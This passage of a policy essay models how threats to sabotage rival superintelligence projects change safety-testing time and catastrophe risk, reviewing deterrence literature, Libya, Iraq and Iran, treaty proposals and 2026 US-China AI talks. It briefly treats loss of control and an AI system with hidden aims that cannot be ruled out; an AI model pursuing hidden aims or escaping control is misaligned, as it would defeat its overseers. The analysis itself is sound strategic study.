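In that model, a state under no threat accepts an 8.3% risk of catastrophe from its finished system. Nothing stops its project, so that is also the total risk. A state that fears a 3% chance of attack each month cuts its safety work from 18 months to 11 and accepts a 16.7% risk. Its project takes 35 months, and if its estimate of the threat is right, only 35% of such projects last that long. The total risk is therefore 35% of 16.7%, or 5.8%. The threat doubles the risk from a finished system but cuts the total risk by almost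 a third.

The state might fear the same 3% monthly hazard even if the attacks never stop a project, perhaps because engineers can restore the work from backups within days. Every project then finishes, and the total risk is 16.7%, twice what it would be without the threat. If the real hazard is about 2% a month, sabotage stops half of the projects, and the total risk is the same as it would be without the threat.

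The table shows the total risk for other combinations.

| Monthly hazard the state fears | No attack stops the project | Real hazard 1% a month | Real hazard 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| 3% | 16.7% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 7.7% |

A sabotage threat is most dangerous when the targeted state fears it much more than it should. Sabotage reduces the risk most when the state does not expect it, but a rival must reveal a threat for it to deter anyone.

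States may fear sabotage more than they need to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. Most attacks on nuclear programmes only delayed them. Missiles would do more damage to a data centre, but a government might hesitate to fire them at a nuclear power. Public talk about bombing data centres could therefore frighten a state without making a successful attack much more likely.

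A threat that begins late in development can also raise the total risk. If it begins six months before development ends, the attacker has little time to succeed, and the total risk rises from 8.3% to 10% even if the project correctly fears a 3% monthly hazard. At that hazard, the threat reduces the total risk only if it begins at least 12 months before development ends, and governments may not take a rival's project seriously that early.

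A threat that never stops a project by force can still reduce the risk if it persuades enough states to give up. In the model, at a feared hazard of 3%, such a threat leaves the risk unchanged if half of the targeted states stop. The threatening state can't easily know in advance whether a rival will give up, since that depends on how much the rival values a negotiated stop.

### What follows a successful attack

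The totals so far include no risk from stopped projects. When the feared hazard and the real hazard are both 3%, attacks stop 65% of projects and reduce the total risk by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction disappears if each successful attack leads, on average, to a 3.8% chance of some other catastrophe.

This could happen, for example, if the state rebuilds. Suppose every stopped project comes back after six months and is never attacked again, and safety research continues at the project's usual pace during the delay. The rebuilt projects would carry a risk of 9.1%, and the total risk would be 11.8%, higher than with no threat. The delay would have to last about 15 months to bring the rebuilt projects' risk down to 3.8%.

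Even this assumes that researchers use the delay well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe an argument for the other side: alignment research progresses mainly when researchers have more capable models to study and to use as assistants. If so, a pause in building better models would help them less than its length suggests, and less still if the attack destroyed the computers they needed.

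Another developer might also finish first. If it were as careful as the unthreatened state in the model, its system would carry an 8.3% risk, and the total risk would be about 11%. A threat aimed at just one of several projects may only change which of them causes an accident.

Sabotage could also start a war. If more than 3.8% of successful attacks led to a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, the threat would do more harm than good. If the war were a tenth as bad, the limit would be 38%. Failed attacks can also start wars, so the true limits are lower. The risks from rebuilding, rival developers and war add together, so a threat can do more harm than good even if each risk is below its own limit.

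The risk of war from sabotage threats should be compared with the risk if nobody made them, since racing can provoke a war too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether a race or a deterrence regime brings the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They point out that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe their rivals would attack. As with nuclear deterrence, there may always be someone who is unaware of the threat.

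### States that were already racing

The case for threats is stronger if the targeted state would have been reckless anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a racing state might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, and compare several powers taking that risk to "global Russian roulette".

In the model, a state with a rival close behind loses 5% of its project's value with each month of delay, rather than 2%. Without any threat, it accepts a 16.7% risk of catastrophe. If it correctly expects a 3% chance each month that an attack will stop the project, the risk from a finished system rises to 22.2%, but only 38% of projects finish, so the total risk falls to 8.5%. If it expects the same attacks but they never work, the total risk is 22.2%, a third higher than with no threat. The same ineffective threat doubled the risk for the patient state.

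The real hazard needed to break even is about 0.9% a month for the racing state and 2% for the patient one, because a state that has already cut most of its tests has fewer left to cut. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM. The effect of a threat therefore depends on what the target would have done without it, which outsiders can only guess.

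Calendar time matters for a similar reason. A threat would not shorten the 18 months of safety work if developers could do all of it during development or at a site the enemy cannot reach. A 3% real hazard would then stop about half the projects during development, and the total risk would fall to 4.1%. But developers cannot test a finished model until development ends.

### The threatening state's own project

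A threat also affects the state that makes it. If it can hold back its rival, it has less reason to hurry. Suppose this halves its cost of delay, from 2% to 1% a month. It then accepts a 4.5% risk on its own project instead of 8.3%. Adding the target's 5.8% gives 10.4%, compared with 16.7% for two unthreatened projects. (Simple addition slightly overstates both figures, because it counts twice the cases in which both projects go wrong.)

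If the target fears the threat but the attacks do not work, the sum is 21.2%. The threatening state's extra caution does not make up for the tests its rival has dropped. Since MAIM is mutual, the threatening state probably faces a threat too, which would push it to hurry again. When both states fear a real 3% hazard, the sum is 11.7%.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, considers a strategy in which the United States sabotages uncooperative Chinese projects, builds a lead of at least a year and uses that lead for alignment research. Marsh calls this "Plan B" and thinks it better than leaving the race to private companies, but much worse than "Plan A", an international agreement to slow down. He writes that sabotage gives a leading state much less time than a deal would and "plausibly leads to WW3". China might escalate if it saw that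 Washington was using the time to seek dominance.

Marsh also thinks the ability to sabotage could lead to an agreement. If China expected to do worse in a race, it would have more reason to negotiate. But the United States would expect to do better, and might lose interest in a deal. He is generally wary of such policies because they are risky and escalatory, and might make a deal less likely.

Any estimate of how long a deal might delay superintelligence is a guess. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays it from 2030 to 2040, but the group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

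### Delaney's estimates

Delaney, who published his review of the debate in December 2025, estimates how likely sabotage is to slow AI down. He assumes that the United States leads and China attacks, and multiplies three probabilities:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He does not go higher partly because many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and because even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon.
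- If China does expect this, there is about a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. China could instead hope to keep up by stealing models, and its leaders might find such an attack hard to order. It would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.
- If China does attack, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

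Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI by at least six months. Delaney leaves open whether such a standoff would last for years, which he thinks depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

His numbers also imply a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China's attacks delay American AI by six months and the United States does not back down. Anyone concerned about lost safety work should worry most about this outcome, because an American project that survived would be under attack and behind schedule.

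Delaney compares three scenarios rather than combining these estimates into a total risk. In the first, sabotage escalates into a nuclear war. In the second, the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. Its value is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future they share. In the third, China does not attack and the United States races. Its value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future under American dominance. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about which to prefer. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some strikes to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to be bad enough would not.

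None of the three scenarios is one in which the United States expects an attack, continues its AI project and tests less. He mentions milder possibilities, such as a limited war or continued racing, but does not assess how they would affect safety work.

Combining his percentages with the model gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. Suppose the United States has no fear of sabotage until an attack happens. It runs the usual 8.3% risk in the 58% of cases with no effective attack, a 16.7% risk in the 17% in which it carries on under attack, and no risk if it backs down. The total is 7.6%, slightly lower than with no threat. If the United States fears attack from the beginning, it cuts its safety work even when China never acts, and the total is 12.5%. Neither figure includes war, any benefit from the six-month delay, or the danger from AI that the two countries later build more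 slowly.

### How sabotage compares with other strategies

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at MIRI, rates four strategies on the risks of losing control of AI, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and lock-in, where the world gets stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, without probabilities.

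| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt to dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, the threat of sabotage is safer than a national project on two counts and no worse on the others. But Barnett and Scher favour a halt and call the other three strategies, including the threat of sabotage, "reckless and dangerous". They warn that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek dominance, both might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. They think this would probably be safer than an arms race but could still end in catastrophe.

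They rate a world in which the threats already work and AI development is slow. A state deciding whether to make a threat must also consider the chance that it will fail. If the targeted state responds by taking over its AI companies and racing, the result may be a US or Chinese national project and a high risk of losing control.

Barnett and Scher say they are very uncertain whether the threats would work. Each country would have to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than its rival could finish it. They also wonder whether sabotage can be repeated, since the target learns from each attack which weakness to fix next. In the model, the real hazard would then fall over the years. If the targeted state's fear did not fall too, a threat that reduced the total risk at first could later increase it.

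## Making the threat depend on the target's safety

All these estimates assume that the risk of attack stays the same however carefully the targeted state behaves. The incentive would change if the state could avoid an attack by testing properly. For that to work, the state would have to believe that it will be attacked if it cuts corners and won't be if it doesn't.

### Why a threat needs a promise

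In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way may as well keep walking. He thought this promise was fairly easy to believe in nuclear deterrence, because a superpower that only wanted to prevent an attack showed its restraint every day by not attacking. A threatener who wants the other side to give something up has a harder time making that promise believable. Someone who retreats a mile at gunpoint will wonder whether the next demand will be for another. AI projects are already running, so a state that threatens one is asking its rival to give something up.

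Pauly finds in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states get their way only about a third of the time. He argues that coercion often fails because targets expect punishment even if they comply. In what he calls the assurance dilemma, making a threat more credible makes the promise not to carry it out less credible.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power causes the dilemma. A strong state is likely to win a later fight too, so its target suspects that giving in will only bring more demands. They think a strong state can compensate by building a reputation for restraint, which means keeping its past bargains and not pressing for more.

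The researchers tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or had pushed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threat and its promise. A stronger China made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while having kept the deal with Vietnam made the promise more believable.

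The participants were ordinary citizens considering a scenario about islands, but Cebul and colleagues expect officials to lean the same way. An AI project raises a problem that the islands did not, because bargains that shift the balance of power are especially hard to enforce. While a targeted state tests or waits, the threatening state's own AI project may be moving ahead, so its promise could become less credible every month.

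Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, use a formal model to show that threats are useful in most disputes, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise follow. In their model, public promises are believable because leaders who break them are punished at home. Covert sabotage weakens that mechanism because voters may never learn that their government broke its promise.

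### A conditional threat in the model

In the model of a threatened project, suppose the threatening state makes a believable promise to attack, at a hazard of 3% a month, only if the project plans less than 24 months of safety work. A state that defies the threat does best with 11 months, as before, and its project is worth 0.12 to it. If it does the full 24 months, its project is worth 0.35, almost as much as the 0.36 it would be worth with no threat. The state therefore complies, and the risk of catastrophe from its finished system is 4.5%, compared with 8.3% without a threat and 16.7% under an unconditional one. This is also lower than the 5.8% total risk when real attacks stop most projects, and no attacks are needed.

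The conditional threat helps even more with a state that is already racing. In the earlier example, the state that loses 5% of its project's value with each month of delay accepts a 16.7% risk when nobody threatens it. Under the conditional threat, complying is worth 0.08 to that state and defying is worth 0.04, so it also does 24 months of safety work.

The promise can work even if a state that complies still expects some attacks, perhaps because it doubts the threatener's word or intelligence service. The table shows how much doubt the patient state can have before it does better to defy the threat.

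| Months of safety work demanded | Risk of catastrophe if completed | Value to the state if no attack comes | Highest monthly hazard at which complying still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.5% | 0.35 | 2.3% |
| 36 | 1.4% | 0.29 | 1.5% |
| 48 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.6% |

To get 24 months, the threatener only has to persuade its rival that complying cuts the hazard by about a quarter, from 3% to 2.3%, but to get 60 months it has to persuade the rival that the cut is four-fifths. A threatener with little credibility should therefore ask for fewer months.

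If a state faked the last six months of the required safety work, the risk would only return to 8.3%, the level without a threat, because a state that no longer feared attack would choose to do about 18 months anyway. A real government might cheat differently. Hurried AI developers tended to keep the tests on their lists and cut the time for studying odd results, and a threat based on the number of visible tests would reward that.

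### What followed compliance in Libya, Iraq and Iran

Three governments have had to decide whether to trust such a promise about weapons programmes. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. According to Cebul and colleagues, before he dismantled his nuclear programme he repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004. In 2011, when Gaddafi turned his army on an uprising, NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

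Cebul and colleagues say the United States "arguably" broke its assurances to Libya. NATO governments said they were protecting civilians, a goal unrelated to Libya's weapons. Other governments were free to reject that distinction, and North Korea announced within days of the first strikes that Libya had been tricked into disarming. Still, the promise had held for more than seven years, longer than the four years the project in the model would need.

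Iraq complied but could not prove it. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme and destroyed his chemical weapons in the 1990s. He had never given a full account of this, partly because he wanted Iran to keep fearing him. He also had little reason to think openness would save him. Cebul and colleagues cite his minister Tariq Aziz's complaint that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack, whether or not it met the inspectors' demands.

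Iran's 2015 agreement was the most carefully designed of the three. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%, and gave inspectors wide access. Sanctions relief followed only after the IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016. Brown University's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes how Pauly uses the Iranian negotiations to argue that a coercer must convince its target that the threat depends on the target's conduct. The agreement did this well for a while, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018, objecting that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles.

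After the United States broke its promise, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, well beyond the 20% it had reached before the deal, and its programme became more dangerous than it had been before the deal. Israel was never a party to the agreement and opposed it throughout, so even if the United States had kept its promise, it could not have guaranteed that nobody would sabotage or bomb Iranian plants.

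Libya and Iran got relief mostly through lifted sanctions rather than an end to sabotage, and both governments had to give up weapons work, not do it more carefully. But both cases show that a bargain with inspections can bring quick and real compliance, and that the promise of relief may not outlast the government that made it. Any project that needs 48 months will run through at least one American presidential election.

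### Why safety is a hard condition to set

A threatening state may want to stop the project however safe it is. More testing makes a rival less likely to lose control of superintelligence, but it doesn't address the other fear behind MAIM, that the rival will keep control and dominate everyone else. A state that fears domination would have the most reason to attack when the tests found no problems, since its rival would then be close to having a superintelligence it could control. The targeted state can realize this too, and would doubt any promise to spare careful projects. To be believable, the promise might have to come with a plan for sharing power or benefits once the system was finished. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, lists assurances about sharing benefits as a subject for further research.

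Good safety tests also reveal what an AI system can do. Testing whether it could help to build a pathogen or break into a power grid means measuring those abilities, and a rival who saw the results would learn how close the project was to its goal. In the model, the state goes back to 11 months of safety work if it expects openness about its tests to push the hazard above 2.3% a month. An outside inspector trusted by both governments could perhaps certify that the tests had taken place without passing on the results.

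Safety is also hard for outsiders to observe. They struggle to tell what a data centre's chips are computing, and have even less chance of learning whether testers followed up a strange result or ignored it. A developer would have to prove that its system had no hidden aims, which is harder than proving, as Saddam had to, that factories and stockpiles no longer existed. Nobody can yet do this even for their own models.

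A developer may also cross a red line gradually. Abecassis describes "salami slicing", in which a state takes many small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. AI systems help researchers a little more with each version, so there may be no single day when research becomes automated. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge "from a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across different fields. In that case a careful state might not know whether it was still complying, and a promise that depended on compliance would do little to reassure it.

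### Five designs

The threat in MAIM already depends partly on how a state develops AI, though not on how safe its project is. If the red line is an intelligence recursion, as Hendrycks has suggested, a state can avoid crossing it by keeping people in charge of its research. However, *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among its critical capabilities. General-purpose models gain such abilities even when nobody is aiming for them, and Abecassis points out that developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be. Inspections would help if the rivals agreed to them, but there might be little time to act on the findings once a recursion had begun.

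Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see both from a distance, so the targeted state knows how to avoid attack and the threatening state can tell whether it has complied. But every large project would cross this line, so a developer that tested for 24 months would be as exposed to attack as one that tested for a week, and a state that refused to stop would still have strong reason to hurry. His seven conditions for successful deterrence cover red lines, credibility and costs, but none requires the threatening state to promise restraint.

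*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty that sets a similar limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, at least until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into them, and both governments would keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance.

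This design depends least on trust, since each side would monitor the other's compliance itself. It also offers a way out through safety, because the halt would end once development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, though that might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not exist. Algorithms also keep improving, so models trained just under the limit would be more capable each year, and the agreement would have to restrict some AI research as well, some of which might be useful for safety. A halt would also need enforcement, and a sabotage threat used for that purpose could come closest to Schelling's description. Abecassis recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2023 TIME article, wanted the signatories to a moratorium to be willing to bomb a data centre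 that broke it. Every state would know the rule in advance, and one that kept it would have no reason to expect an attack.

Mazarr would drop the threat. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would include this commitment in its published doctrine. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would back them with better intelligence about AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger defences for AI sites and for society generally. If both states believed the promises, the risk in the model would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%. It would fall no further because nobody would gain by testing for longer than they wanted to. His defences also include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which could shut out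 the reviewers who check its safety.

The AGI Rideout strategy would reduce what a state loses by being slow. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival does with advanced AI, so that it could survive coming second. They do not aim to restrict the pace of AI progress or to win the race, but a state that could survive coming second would have less reason to hurry. In the model, halving what an unthreatened state loses by delay lowers its risk to 4.5%, the same as the conditional threat does.

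Rideout's advantage is that it needs no promise from anybody, and a government could start on it alone. It is unknown whether defences could halve the harm from delay. Companies would still compete for customers, and a safer United States would not ease the pressure on a Chinese project unless China prepared in the same way.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

Any assurance between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would probably start from the talks they opened in 2026. Officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On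 AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The announced terms contain no promise to leave each other's AI projects alone. The channel could still help prevent one government from wrongly concluding that the other had attacked it. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to show that it had not ordered an attack. A government whose training run failed for no obvious reason might also want to use the channel. An investor quoted in the article asked who would answer at each end and whether the text defined an incident.

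Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. By late November there was no public sign of a working hotline or a separate round of the dialogue. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

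Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. If they did, each would learn a little about how carefully the other works, and a threat that depends on the target's safety could not work without that knowledge. But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The day after the meeting, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chinese officials who believed him would have little reason to expect that testing a model carefully would protect it.
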